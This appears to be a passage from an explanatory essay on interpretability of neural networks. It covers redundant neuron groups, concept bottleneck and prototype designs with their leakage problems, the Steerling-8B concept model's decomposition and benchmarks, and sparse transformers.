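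The recent work is good evidence that individual neurons are more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. It removes some of the best-known examples of superposition but does not refute the superposition hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data represent more features than they have neurons, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. Weak activations, which the Goodfire work mostly sets aside, could also carry features in superposition.

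### Is there only one explanation?

In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a two-step riddle about the film *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons connected with the film changes its answer to "Simba", the main character. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. The experiment used three smaller models and up to 11 two-step questions for each, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model answers only the first step ("France"). This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the final one to the intermediate one, but doing the same to 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

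| Model | Answers changed by the full group | Smallest subset that changed the *Lion King* answer | Questions where two separate subsets each changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Two researchers could each find a different one of two separate subsets and present it as the mechanism, each supported by a real intervention. Separate subsets were common when the model had only a slight preference for its original answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it had a strong one (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Yavuz didn't test Cammarata's 18 neurons or any model as large as Qwen3-32B.

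Shilov and colleagues found similar redundancy among the six neurons that respond to "an". One of them preserves most of the effect when the other five are removed, but removing only that neuron makes almost no difference. Similarly, fixing one of the applicant's problems under the OR model changed nothing because the other was still there. A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron destroys the effect.

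Others have found more than one explanation for whole circuits. Yavuz describes earlier work in which Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. In large language models, Chen and colleagues found circuits with different structures that were all sparse and faithful for the same task.

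If two sets of neurons can each change "Paris" to "France", the network has redundancy, but this doesn't cast doubt on whether the model relies on the mention of the Eiffel Tower. Changing the landmark in the question would settle whether it does. It is a more serious problem if two interpretations of the same circuit disagree about which concept it represents, because then the network's internals support more than one explanation of the model's answer. Yavuz recommends that researchers who demonstrate an effect by changing a group of neurons also report what happens when the neurons take their values from similar questions, how small a subset has the same effect, and how strongly the model preferred its original answer.

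## Can large neural networks be built so that their features can be checked?

Yavuz found competing explanations in networks that nobody had designed to be read. Developers can instead decide before training which parts of a network people should be able to read. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey such designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a design as interpretable in itself only if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. The additive pneumonia model meets this condition with inputs that doctors already understand. A single pixel means very little, so a network for images or text first has to compute features that people can read.

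### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck network, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, works in two stages. The first stage is an ordinary neural network that gives the input a value from 0 to 1 for each concept on a list people have chosen. The second stage computes the answer from those values alone, usually as a weighted sum. The training examples need labels for both the concepts and the answers, and training penalises errors in both.

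Suppose a network tells robins from bullfinches using three concepts, and computes these values for one photograph:

| Concept | Value | Weight for robin | Weight for bullfinch | Adds to robin | Adds to bullfinch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Black cap | 0.8 | −3 | 3 | −2.4 | 2.4 |
| Thin bill | 0.1 | 3 | −2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | −0.3 | 4.0 |

The network answers "bullfinch". The red breast adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't help separate the two birds. The black cap contributes most to bullfinch's lead over robin. If a birdwatcher sees that the "cap" is only a shadow and sets its value to 0, the scores become 2.1 for robin and 1.6 for bullfinch, and the answer changes to "robin".

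### Concept leakage

The weights show how the answer depends on a number labelled "black cap", but not what the first stage responds to when it computes that number.

Suppose most of the bullfinches in the training pictures stood in snow. If the two stages train together, the first stage can reduce the error on species by setting "black cap" to 0.4 when it detects snow but no cap, and to 0 when it detects neither. Anything below 0.5 counts as "no cap", so the concept labels still look perfectly accurate. A robin whose bill is partly hidden might have values of 0.9 for the red breast and 0.4 for the thin bill. On grass, it scores 3.0 for robin and 1.0 for bullfinch. In snow, it scores 1.8 for robin and 2.2 for bullfinch, so the network misclassifies it. Someone reading the weights would wrongly attribute the error to the cap rather than the snow.

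Researchers call this concept leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the concept values in trained networks carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, and that the natural ways of preventing this do not fully work. One remedy is to train the stages separately, so that training does not reward the first stage for encoding extra information about the species. But if black caps and snow often appear together in the training pictures, a separately trained first stage may still use snow as a shortcut for detecting caps. A developer can test for both leakage and this shortcut by adding snow to pictures and checking whether the "black cap" value changes.

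Gao and colleagues write that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard useful information that no concept on the list covers. Hybrid designs add a side channel of unnamed values, which recovers accuracy but also lets the network encode unlisted features, such as snow, where they are hard to check. CB-LLM, a hybrid for language models, uses an extra training objective to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel. This keeps the network from encoding a named concept such as "black cap" there, but it can still use the channel for anything that isn't on the list.

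### Prototype networks

Prototype networks don't need a list of named concepts. They justify an answer by showing parts of training pictures that resemble parts of the new one. Rudin helped to develop the best-known example, ProtoPNet, which appeared in 2019. It turns a photograph into a grid of cells, each with its own list of numbers. A prototype is a similar list that comes from one cell of a training picture, such as the cell containing a bullfinch's cap. If *d* is the distance between the prototype and the closest cell in the new picture, their similarity is

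ln[ (*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + ε) ],

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 4 gives about 0.2. The network multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up, as in the table of concepts, and the user sees each matching pair of patches side by side.

The network compares lists of numbers rather than the patches people see, so the display doesn't show whether two caps matched because of their colour, their outline or the blur in both photographs. A cell's numbers can also depend on a much wider area than the patch shown to the user. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that both deliberately crafted noise and ordinary JPEG compression could distort ProtoPNet's matching and produce decisions that made no sense to people. The similarity scores correctly describe the last step of the computation,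 but to find out whether the network relies on the cap's colour, a user still has to change the colour and run the network again.

### Steerling-8B

Concept bottlenecks used to be small. In 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers built and tested it. They work for Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in good results. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that runs on the model.

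No existing list of concepts covered everything in a language model's training text, so the team made one. Another language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. The team grouped these into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. The resulting concepts include broad themes, narrow technical topics and tone. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text. These labels are rough. An automated judge gave them an average score of 2.94, on a scale where 3 means that a concept is "moderately present" in a passage.

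Steerling-8B gets each possible token's score by multiplying its final internal values, *h*, by a list of weights *W* for that token. Its concept module first splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε.

Here *k* is the sum of the named concepts. Each concept has a direction, which the model multiplies by the concept's activation, a value from 0 to 1. The second part, *u*, is a similar sum over about 100,000 concepts that the model forms for itself during training and that have no names. The residual ε is whatever is left. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits in the same way:

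score = *k* · *W* + *u* · *W* + ε · *W*.

Suppose the concept "winter sports" has an activation of 0.5, and its direction multiplied by the weights for "ski" gives 4. The concept then adds 2 to the score for "ski", so setting its activation to zero and leaving the other terms alone lowers the score by exactly 2.

The three parts add up to *h* exactly because the residual is defined as the difference between *h* and the two concept sums. They would add up even if the concepts were random directions, so the exact sum doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact decomposition can still explain little if the model relies mostly on the residual. They therefore drop parts of the residual at random during training, which discourages the model from depending on it. They also limit each token to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, although 160 terms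 are still too many for a person to hold in mind.

### A familiar way to be absent

Training replaces random tokens with a mask token, and Steerling-8B learns to predict the originals. A mask is therefore a familiar input, unlike a grey square shown to a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. If a user masks the word "snow" and the output changes, the change is unlikely to be due to the mask being unfamiliar.

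Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the change in the output score when a mask replaces that token. But their tool computes integrated gradients along a path from the mask to the token. The model's training inputs include both ends of that path but not the blends in between. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also applies to integrated gradients, even if the baseline appeared in training. For a single word, masking it and running the model again avoids both problems.

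### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues propose five conditions that a model must meet to be "inherently interpretable". The conditions apply to particular kinds of explanation, so a model can meet them for its concepts and fail them for its input tokens.

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B's concepts try to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The features in the explanation take part in computing the output | The concepts feed into the token scores |
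| Agreement | The explanation predicts how much the output will change if someone changes a feature | Each concept's direct contribution is exact |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for changes of that kind | The model practised with added concepts |
| Interpretation | The description that people read matches what the feature encodes | Training ties activations to labels, and the team rated the names |
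| Coverage | The features account for at least a chosen share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | The team measured the share that the residual contributes |

For agreement, the explanation's predicted change in a token's score must be within a chosen tolerance of the actual change.

A model can meet the first three conditions and still have leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Removing it changes the score by exactly the predicted amount, but a user can't tell from the name that information about gender was removed too. A bottleneck therefore makes the predicted effect of removing a concept correct more or less automatically, but it is harder to ensure that the concepts are named accurately and account for enough of the score.

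Steering Steerling-8B worked better after extra training. Users can steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal values at earlier layers. When the team tried this after the main training run, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however large the addition. The team concluded that this was because training had not included such additions, so they added short training phases that did. The average score for how strongly the intended concept appeared in the text then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. The score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06, still below the 1.59 that the earlier version had scored when the team simply asked for the concept in a prompt.

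### How much runs through named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage with a ratio they call "concept contribution":

(|*k* · *W*| + |*u* · *W*|) ÷ (|*k* · *W*| + |*u* · *W*| + |ε · *W*|).

The ratio averaged 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after the team trained the model to follow instructions. But it includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it doesn't show how much of the output a user can read. The named concepts could contribute nearly all of the 0.876 or nearly none of it.

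The ratio also ignores signs. If the named concepts add 6 to a score, the unnamed concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 92%, but removing the residual would halve the final score from 2 to 1.

Other evidence also suggests that most of the model's performance doesn't depend on the residual. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues tried a design without a residual, the model lost so much capability that they kept the residual.

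People can try to name the other 100,000 concepts after training, but that is again post-hoc explanation. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the unnamed concepts typically score 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence and the named ones 0.35 to 0.45, though the two distributions overlap considerably.

### Are the names accurate?

Madsen and colleagues tested the names in two ways. In one, nine participants saw lists of words typical of passages with a given label, without seeing the label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent. Participants then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts.

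This supports the names as descriptions of the labelled passages, but it doesn't test what the trained model encodes under those names. To test that, the team listed the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most and had a language model rate how well they matched the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that the tokens partially represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do. Even with that average, many concepts could have poor matches.

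A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do feed into the model's scores, which partly answers the objection. But a concept could be active on the right passages and still push the output in a direction that has little to do with its name. The token ratings test for this, and they suggest that the directions usually fit the names moderately well.

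Neither test would catch the kind of leakage in the bird example. Guide Labs reports that the model detects its named concepts with an AUC of 96.2%. But the leaky "black cap" value could have an AUC of 100% if every bird with a cap scored above the 0.4 that snow produces. A better test would change something that the concept's name doesn't mention, such as the gender of the athletes in a passage about sports, and check whether the "sports" activation changes.

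Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The layers that compute the concept activations are as opaque as those of any other language model. A user can see that "winter sports" raised the score for "ski", but not why "winter sports" became active. The model also retrieves training passages similar to its output, but the researchers say this similarity does not show that the passages caused the output.

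One argument for fixing the concepts before training is that it reduces the Rashomon problem, because the explanations from every training run then use the same concepts. This makes the models easier to compare, but two of them could still give the same concept very different weights.

### What the design costs

On seven benchmarks, the base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8% overall, ranging from 48.2% (Llama 2 7B) to 67.3% (OLMo 2 7B). The gap was wider for the versions trained to follow instructions, where Steerling-8B scored 33.6% and five peers averaged 45.4%.

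These comparisons can't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts, because the models also differ in compute, data and training method. Madsen and colleagues blame some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses on masking too many tokens late in training and on too little mathematics and code in the data.

A better test is to train the same network with and without the concept module. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, did this at three model sizes and found that the learning curves nearly overlapped. They describe interpretability as a "fixed tax". Madsen and colleagues repeated the comparison with more sizes and compute budgets. For ordinary next-token models, ten times the compute lowered the best achievable loss by about 13% without the concept module and 15% with it. For models that fill in masked tokens, the figures were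 about 11% and 15%.

The models with concepts probably improved faster with scale because the concept module held back the smallest ones. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a network with 10 million other parameters, but only 4% of Steerling-8B. Still, there was no sign that adding concepts worsened the loss more at larger scales. The largest of these paired runs took about 1/250 of the compute used to train Steerling-8B, so applying this result to bigger models is an extrapolation. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models.

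### Other ways to build in structure

Gao and colleagues describe several designs that don't require labelled concepts. A Backpack language model gives each word a fixed set of "sense vectors", one for each of several meanings, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. People can inspect which words each sense vector makes more likely. Codebook models replace a network's internal values with combinations of entries from a learned list, and people must then work out what the entries mean. B-cos networks use modified layers so that a linear summary of the computation follows the evidence in the input more closely.

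In a Backpack model, the rest of the network still sets how much weight each sense gets. Someone can see how the riverside sense of "bank" affects the output, but not why the network gave that sense its weight. Steerling-8B has the same limitation, and so does Attri-Net, the X-ray classifier whose readable last step uses maps from a neural network.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) proposes using the language model only to extract facts and leaving the decision to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities. For a benefit application, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents. The network would then compute whether the applicant is eligible, and the applicant could challenge any link in it. The paper reports no experiments, and Leonelli calls the translation from text into variables the most uncertain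 part. If something else in the file affected the language model's reading of "income", the diagram would hide it, just as the "black cap" value hid the snow.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Training can also push neurons to specialise without anyone choosing concepts in advance. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, but for each token the layer keeps only the 8 largest activations and sets the others to zero:

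layer output = *V*₂ · TopK(ReLU(*V*₁ · *x*)).

Here *x* is the layer's input, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are tables of weights, and TopK keeps the 8 largest values. The output is therefore a sum of at most 8 terms, one for each active neuron.

To measure how readable the neurons were, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 of them from the texts that activated each one most. The model then had to use only the description to sort 20 new texts into those that activated the neuron and those that did not.

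| Network | Share of texts sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.866 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 0.605 |
| Random guessing | 0.500 |

The dense network with the same number of neurons did much worse, so the improvement comes from limiting how many neurons are active. The test used here is the easier kind, which an incomplete description can pass. The low scores for small dense networks don't refute the claim that neurons in much larger models are already readable.

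The researchers then looked for the neurons behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 neurons on, it kept 95% of that probability. With those 11 off and all the others on, it kept about 20%, so other neurons can partly replace them. One of the 11 responds to hunger. Setting its activation to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the original probability. These circuits leave out attention, which moves information between tokens, so they explain only some of the computation.

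The sparse network needs eight times as many neurons in each layer to match the dense network's loss. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. They think this increase would be practical in larger models, but their evidence comes from one small design and very simple text. Other researchers have instead forced most of the connections between neurons to be zero, which also produces compact circuits.

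The sparse model is also useful for testing post-hoc tools, because the terms that make up each layer's output are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. On average, the autoencoder's best match for a neuron's true direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.47. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. They also trained a smaller dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.
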